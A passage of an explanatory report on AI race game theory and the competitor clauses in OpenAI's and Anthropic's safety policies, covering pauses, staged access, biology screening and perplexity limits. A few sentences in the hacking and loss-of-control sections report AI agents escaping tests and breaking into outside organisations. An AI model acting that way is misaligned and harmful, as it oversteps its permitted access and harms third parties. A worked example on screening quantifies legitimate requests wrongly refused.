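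Askell and colleagues define cooperation as spending enough on safety, security and social impact to keep the risks tolerable, which can include delaying a release. Companies would still compete on everything else. An agreement to slow down is more demanding because it limits the very thing frontier developers compete on, so a company that keeps to it alone is at a greater disadvantage. Companies could first build trust through less risky steps. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports. It also lists an agreement to pause development if a model breaches certain safety thresholds.

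Cooperation is also easier when companies expect to deal with each other again, because they can reward it and punish cheating. Modeling the problem as a single-round game therefore makes it look worse than it is. But Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round. If a company could automate AI research and pull far ahead within months, its rivals might never get the chance to punish it. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make slowing down both more urgent and harder to arrange.

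People disagree about which game theory model fits the AI race. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual explanation for why companies keep building dangerous AI ("if we don't build it, they will") and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Those estimates can change which choice looks best. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6, but each unsafe player loses everything if disaster strikes.

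With those payoffs, if the chance of disaster is below about 13 per cent, two unsafe players do better on average than two safe ones, so they have no reason to cooperate. Between about 13 and 52 per cent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 52 and 92 per cent, they are in a Stag Hunt, and above 92 per cent, each player does better by being safe whatever the other does. These percentages depend on the size of the prize in this experiment, and they leave out harm to anyone except the players. The pattern still helps explain the dispute between Huang and Amodei, because someone who thinks the risk is zero sees no collective action problem.

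### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

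A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. A team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore more careful when capability matters more, when they dislike each other less,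 and when there are fewer of them. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams set s at 0.4 and have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Surprisingly, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, a 33 per cent risk when each team knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk when every team knows all capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to have any chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

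This result has exceptions. Total ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams have a 50 per cent risk of disaster with no information, 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can also reduce risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

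Today's frontier developers can hardly be totally ignorant of where they and their rivals stand, since they test their own systems constantly and can use the ones their rivals release. More importantly, the teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. They learn how strong their rivals are, but never whether a rival has kept a promise. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about publishing how close the race is, but it is little help in deciding whether developers should let inspectors in.

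### What happens when developers can respond to each other?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, on a scale where full-speed development is 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

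The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a lasting slowdown. If it is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the Stag Hunt. Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

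In Fudenberg and Koh's example from the middle range, with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down alone until its rival catches up. Slowing down loses the firm only about 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down.

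The firms can sustain a slowdown in this middle range without a regulator if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other breaks away. The threat of a renewed race deters a firm from breaking away, as the penalty L does in the worked example. The threat is less effective when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. If its internal models stay hidden for long enough, the threat no longer deters it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to shorten this delay.

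Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, is less encouraging about transparency. Stopping is permanent, and each firm worries that its rival may be a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. Better monitoring can at first make things worse here, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped loses less by waiting for the rival to go first. Still faster monitoring restores the early stop.

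A conditional commitment, such as Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, protects a developer from being the only one to hold back. But if every developer makes the same promise and waits for proof that the others have stopped, nobody stops. Developers need a common start date, or one developer willing to pause first for a short time.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the risk of catastrophe when three equal developers race through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists. Each developer spends 50 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

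If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This gain is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve, but Gan's formulas imply that the slower developer's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from one in three to roughly one in 80.

Gan also calculates how much benefit a developer would need before accepting another month's delay. A racing developer would accept it only if the month cut the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize, and the rest from each developer counting only its own share of the harm its speed causes.

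These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that developers choose to spend half their computing power on research. At a 25 per cent risk, competition for the prize explains much less of the gap between racing and the common rule. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because it requires only that arriving first is valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

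*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market in the model passes a critical size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect building it to leave them worse off. A company's decision to keep racing is therefore poor evidence that its managers think the result will be good.

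### Leaders, followers and outsiders

Most of these models start with equal competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes a race between two identical players, and acknowledges that the real race may have more. In practice, a slowdown affects a leader and a follower differently. The leader keeps its lead if everyone stops where they are, but the follower catches up if only the leader stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower runs at full speed until it draws level, and both firms start to pace their development only after that. An agreement that looks fair to one company may therefore look like a surrender to another, even when both want to slow down.

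A leader also has more room to be careful alone. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, when all capabilities are public, the leading team can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e without giving the runner-up a reason to take extra risks to overtake it. This fits the delays that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted so far, which put them at some disadvantage but are unlikely to put either out of the race. The models suggest that developers will slow down alone by weeks when they have a lead of months, and that longer delays will require other developers to slow down too.

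But Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms may refuse to wait if AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because the wait would be long and the danger would continue in the meantime. The leader then prefers to race and keep its lead. If this is right, a slowdown gets harder to arrange the longer developers put it off.

A rival outside the agreement can undo much of it. In the worked example with several rivals, one company that races leaves every company that holds back with 0. That is probably too pessimistic, because a weak outsider may need years to catch up. Followers also often save time by building on the leader's work, which Askell and colleagues list among the advantages of entering a market late. If followers depend heavily on copying, they will slow down somewhat when the leaders do. The case for a slowdown depends more on how far this is true of Chinese developers than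 on most of the theory, and that can't be determined from any of these models.

The risk of slowing down alone also depends on whether any company can win the race permanently. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead without there ever being a final winner. In such a race, a developer can recover from a six-week delay. But if one company could use recursive self-improvement to gain a permanent lead, the same delay might decide which company gains it. A developer that believes a permanent lead is possible therefore has more reason to want a slowdown, but is also more reluctant to be the first to slow down.

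### Can caution win staff and customers?

Amodei thinks these models are incomplete because caution can be a competitive advantage. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar ones. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

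In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if holding brought a developer staff and customers worth more than 1, it would become the better choice whatever the rival did. The argument therefore makes sense in theory, but it depends on the size of the effect. The main evidence is Amodei's own account, which gives no figures. New recruits also have a reason to name a practice that their future employer is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters.

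Competition for staff probably has the strongest effect on practices that are easy to copy. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within a day. By early December, no rival was known to have matched Anthropic's six-week training delay, although rivals had had only a few days to respond. Competition for staff may therefore raise safety standards a good deal without making anyone slow down.

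Critics of the Race to the Top object that a safety-minded company also speeds up the race it joins. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The formal models mostly support the objection. In Gan's calibration, going from two developers to three raises the share of computing power each devotes to research from 11 to 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also find that an extra team usually increases the danger.

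However, the extra competitor in those models is no more careful than the others. A more careful company whose methods spread could reduce the overall danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances, though a public body is under less pressure to make money than Anthropic is. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so Amodei's claim that the company reduces the total risk is very hard to test. Even if he is right, critics can reply that copying Anthropic's practices is not enough if those practices are inadequate.

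Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for staying in front. If Anthropic could keep much of its influence over other developers as a close second, it could slow down on its own more than it has so far.

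## How do rivals' actions enter a developer's own safety policy?

Amodei's Race to the Top depends on developers copying each other's good practices, but bad practices can spread too. Some developers' safety policies include a competitor clause, which makes their safeguards or pauses depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its safeguards after a rival behaves carelessly. Anthropic promises extra caution when its rivals are careful or far behind, and promises much less otherwise.

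### OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two capability thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

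A rival triggers the clause by developing or releasing a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but it must first "rigorously confirm" the rival's action and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

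OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the rival's safeguards are weaker. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it came out.

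It is unclear whether the clause can lift the halt on Critical models. OpenAI lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, so its managers could read the clause as permission to keep developing a Critical model once a careless rival had one. They could also read it as covering only protections such as filters and security controls. The question became practical on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

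Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have already deployed. The Safety Advisory Group considers this risk whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions in the marginal risk clause don't apply to this judgement, so OpenAI doesn't have to stay more protective than the rival. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but can redact or summarise it.

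Rivals have less influence over which models count as dangerous. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model from a rival cannot make OpenAI's look harmless by comparison. Anthropic similarly sets one of its weapons thresholds against a baseline in which the best AI models available are those from 2023.

OpenAI may have changed the clause since. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. But when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI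 had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it seems not to have done so in time.

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. By 18 November, a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 clause is the latest known wording.

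OpenAI addresses legal duties, such as those under the European Union's AI Act, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. There, the company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. A competitor clause can loosen only the requirements a company has chosen to set for itself, not its legal obligations.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's policy at the time, the threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a comparable model from a rival could keep Meta's model below it. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is meant to prevent this. Google DeepMind and Meta may have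 changed their wording since then, and it is unclear whether xAI would let rivals' conduct affect its safeguards.

### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The pledge applied whatever rivals did. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

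Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, called it the policy's most significant update yet (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It has revised the policy four more times, most recently, as far as is known, on 8 July. An appendix to that version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

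| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about competitors | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
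| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. By doubling, Anthropic means two years of progress in one, so if developers' effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

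A model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate AI research would therefore not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic plans to protect such models whatever its rivals do. Its commitments about competitors mainly concern recursive self-improvement, where it thinks the largest risks may lie.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but it thought the scenario likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

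Critics reply that a commitment made without regard to rivals is supposed to hold even when rivals are advancing quickly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and he treats the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments.

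The timing gives the critics some support, because Anthropic changed the policy when its models seemed to be getting close to one of the old thresholds for automating AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that they had reached it. But crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing the risks from models with bad goals and how it had reduced them, and it published a similar report for its newest model anyway. The old pledge might not have stopped anything that spring, since crossing the threshold didn't trigger an automatic pause.

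Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April. Its six-week training delay in November seems to have been such a choice. Outsiders could have held Anthropic to its old pledge, at least until it rewrote the policy, but they can't hold it to a pause that is optional.

More changes are likely. In a roadmap published on 19 October, Anthropic said rules on deploying dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the speed of research. It plans to have a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic hoped to formalise its recent voluntary steps over time.

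### The June offer to slow down

The second promise in the table lets Anthropic resume as soon as its protection matches its rivals'. Anthropic went further in an essay on recursive self-improvement that its in-house institute published in June 2026. It said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did, even if its own safeguards were already as good as theirs.

Anthropic revised its safety policy about a month after the essay came out, but none of the five changes it listed added the offer to the policy. As a result, no company officer has a stated duty to check whether rivals have slowed down, and Anthropic doesn't have to explain itself if rivals slow down and it doesn't.

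In the essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause needs an agreed start, an agreed end and someone to decide whether the conditions for each are met. The competitor clauses already in force meet only part of that standard. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a "significant" lead has a start and an end, but the size of that lead is undefined. OpenAI's clause has a fairly clear start but no end. In both cases, the company that would lose out by holding back also decides whether the conditions are met.

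### What happens after a careless release?

Suppose a rival releases a model about as capable as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, with safeguards that users can easily get around. Suppose it can also help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

OpenAI would class its own comparable model as High and would normally need strong safeguards before deploying it. If it confirmed that the rival's safeguards were weaker, it could relax its own, as long as it announced this and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic has no clause that would let it do the same. It plans to keep at least its current protections against this threat, including programs that screen requests and answers, whatever other companies do, though it does not guarantee this.

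The result changes if the models can fully automate AI research. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies then, because Anthropic has no lead over a rival with a comparable model, and the rival's safeguards are too weak to trigger the second promise. Anthropic's pre-2026 policy would have required it to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready, but the current policy allows it to go ahead. The June offer doesn't apply either, since the rival hasn't slowed down. OpenAI would class such a model as Critical and halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, unless it read its marginal risk clause as allowing it to continue.

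If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these risk reports. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, must also approve the report.

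This is a stronger internal check than the one in OpenAI's clause, and it could give legislators useful evidence, because a company's public admission that its whole industry is taking high risks is a good argument for regulating the industry. But the public may learn of the decision late. Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months. For a model it uses only internally, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

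In practice, neither company would know this much about its rival. OpenAI complained about this in its 30 November statement, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its scenarios applies.

This uncertainty affects the two companies' clauses in opposite ways. OpenAI needs evidence of what a rival is doing before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic may continue unless it has evidence that requires it to delay. OpenAI's main clause is therefore safer when evidence is missing, although the Safety Advisory Group can judge baseline risk without confirming what rivals are doing. Embedded evaluators could matter more for Anthropic's commitments, because they could provide the evidence that would trigger them.

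### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

The best argument for a competitor clause is that some safeguards achieve nothing once attackers can use another model. Suppose attackers get dangerous help from a rival's model 40 per cent of the time and from OpenAI's 2 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until attackers succeed 30 per cent of the time, its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. Whether this does any harm depends on how many of the attackers who succeed with OpenAI's model would also have succeeded with the rival's.

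If everyone who can get past OpenAI's relaxed safeguards can also get past the rival's, an attacker who tries both models still succeeds 40 per cent of the time. In that case, OpenAI's stricter safeguards were a sacrifice that didn't reduce the risk. But if success with one model is independent of success with the other, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards raises the attacker's chance from 41 to 58 per cent. Staying more protective than the rival is therefore a weak requirement. The public depends much more on OpenAI's judgement that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

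The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. If OpenAI's agents escape from a test and attack another company, as they did in July, a rival's weak safeguards don't reduce the damage. Two badly contained models are more dangerous than one, so OpenAI would benefit from containing its own model even if no other developer contained theirs.

Anthropic's argument for continuing is that a careful developer that stops will lose its influence over technology that others go on building. This argument doesn't depend on attackers switching models. If Anthropic is right, pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe, even though it removes the danger from Anthropic's own model. How much safety Anthropic adds by staying at the frontier is as hard to test here as it was for the Race to the Top, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in believing that it adds a lot.

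If Anthropic has no clear lead, a single careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to release it from both promises to delay. The least careful developer therefore sets the standard for when Anthropic must wait, which is close to the outcome Anthropic said it feared. That developer has much less influence over Anthropic's other safeguards, because Anthropic plans to keep those anyway. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a rival's carelessness can directly weaken OpenAI's safeguards, though only to a level still above the rival's.

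Clauses about competitors can also make an agreement more attractive. Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research protect their weights even from well-funded teams of attackers, which is expensive. But it adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to those weights. A developer that joined such a regime could therefore spend less on security, as well as worry less about falling behind.

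## Why do developers accept limits on some classes of model and not others?

Anthropic plans to protect a model that could help make biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But its rivals' actions would partly determine how long it held back a model that could automate AI research. Other developers also treat classes of model differently. Hardly any object to keeping hacking tools from the public, but none is known to support a ban on superintelligence.

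One possible explanation is that developers most readily support limits that let them keep training models and earning most of their revenue. Limits on hacking, biology, self-improvement, superintelligence and open weights have very different costs for developers, so comparing support for them is a reasonable test of this hypothesis.

### Models with advanced hacking ability

A model that finds security flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Staged access gives selected users a head start on repairs by letting them look for flaws in their own systems before the public gets the same abilities.

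Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary hostile to the company, quotes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but reserved the full hacking features for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Restricting only some abilities is much cheaper for the developer than delaying the whole model, because most customers want help with other things, such as programming or writing, and OpenAI can sell them that straight away. Anthropic had to wait four months before it could sell Mythos to everyone.

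Developers rarely oppose staged access. Even Zuckerberg and Huang, who reject a coordinated slowdown, accept that a company may hold back its own model until it is safe. Anthropic has since put off the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

But staged access does little to stop models from attacking someone without being asked to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases besides the Hugging Face breach. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, in one case by guessing passwords. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three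 organisations. These breaches all happened during testing, so restricting who could buy the models would not have prevented them. Developers would have to limit testing and internal use, which slows their own research.

### Models that could help make biological weapons

Developers usually limit the answers a model gives about biology. They still train and sell the model, but they add programs that screen requests and block dangerous help. Most customers never ask how to grow a virus, so developers lose little revenue.

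Developers are much less willing to remove the biological knowledge itself. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News in November 2025 (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*) that the abilities that help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that help make vaccines and treatments. Medicine is also central to the companies' case for building AI. Amodei trained as a biologist and says he moved into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research.

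Screening also hinders legitimate work, mainly by scientists. Suppose a developer gets a million biology requests, of which ten come from people trying to build a weapon. A program that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones would stop nine of the ten, but it would also refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests. These numbers are made up, but the imbalance is realistic whenever dangerous users are rare. Developers can reduce the problem by letting verified researchers bypass the screen, but they must then worry about stolen accounts and dishonest researchers.

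Amodei's and Hassabis's plans both include tests for biological risks, but neither would require developers to stop building models that are good at biology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have proposed a ban on superintelligence, want to go further. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said their bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons. If Graham is right about the overlap, it would be hard to do that without losing some of the medical research.

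### Models used to build their successors

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period limits research on making future models more capable, work that customers never see. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could extend that wait substantially.

Häggström's waiting period is an attempt to draw a line within a wide range of activities. He quotes Amodei's point that AI companies have for years used models to filter training data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other extreme. A ban on all AI help would stop a lot of ordinary programming, while a ban on full automation might come into force too late. The waiting period allows AI help, but not from the newest model until some time has passed.

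Anthropic exempts safety work, so its researchers can use a new model for security and alignment (making a model act as people intend) as soon as the company has approved it for internal use. This gives them a head start with the best available model. But safety work overlaps with work on making models more capable. For example, a better method of catching a model's mistakes can make the model safer and also help engineers train a more capable one. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

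Anthropic can keep using its old model during the wait, so the setback depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of W days sets the company back by W(1 − 1/r) days. A model that speeds up research by 25 per cent would set Anthropic back 2.8 days under its own rule, and 12 to 18 days under Amodei's proposed law. If the model doubled the speed, the setback would be seven days under the rule and 30 to 45 days under the law. The setback is therefore small while AI is a modest help, and grows as AI takes over the work, which is when the danger is greatest.

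Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. Even his total of 84 days over six generations of Claude is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes the company would make no progress during each wait. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, the total would be 42 days. The total would reach 84 days only if nearly all progress depended on the newest model, as it might once recursive self-improvement had taken off. Even in that case, Amodei's proposed minimum would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations, far less than the many years that some critics think safety work needs.

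Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that someone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, so Anthropic should not make its longer wait conditional on a law that binds everyone. Whether this would help depends on how much of the danger rivals would create anyway. There is some support for Häggström in Gan's model, where a developer that slowed alone reduced the chance of catastrophe but gave up nearly all its chance of winning the commercial prize.

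Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, finds even the longer wait inadequate. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company's models were already improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought much of this speedup came from the help of AI.

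Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. He told readers that Anthropic may lengthen it over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). His defence is reasonable for a first experiment, since Anthropic can learn how to separate the two kinds of research before a law requires it. But accepting a delay of a few days is weak evidence that a developer would accept one of several months.

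### Superintelligence and the perplexity measure

OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, even if safety research succeeds. It reasons that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, however well developers have aligned it. It calls the limits "evolving" because developers could raise them as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

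Such limits need a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Models predict text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens, if p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

To calculate perplexity, we take the logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, average the logarithms, change the sign and undo the logarithm. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1.

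OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number and tests its models on its own internal code. The table converts Pachocki's figures to ordinary perplexity, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
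| One of the recent models | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text, and that later training mainly draws out abilities already there. Ordinary tests become less useful as models master them, but researchers have tracked perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, since the early language models. He expects that AI could find major improvements to pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than people improve ways to monitor models. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross it only after a specific advance in safety. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought,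 the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

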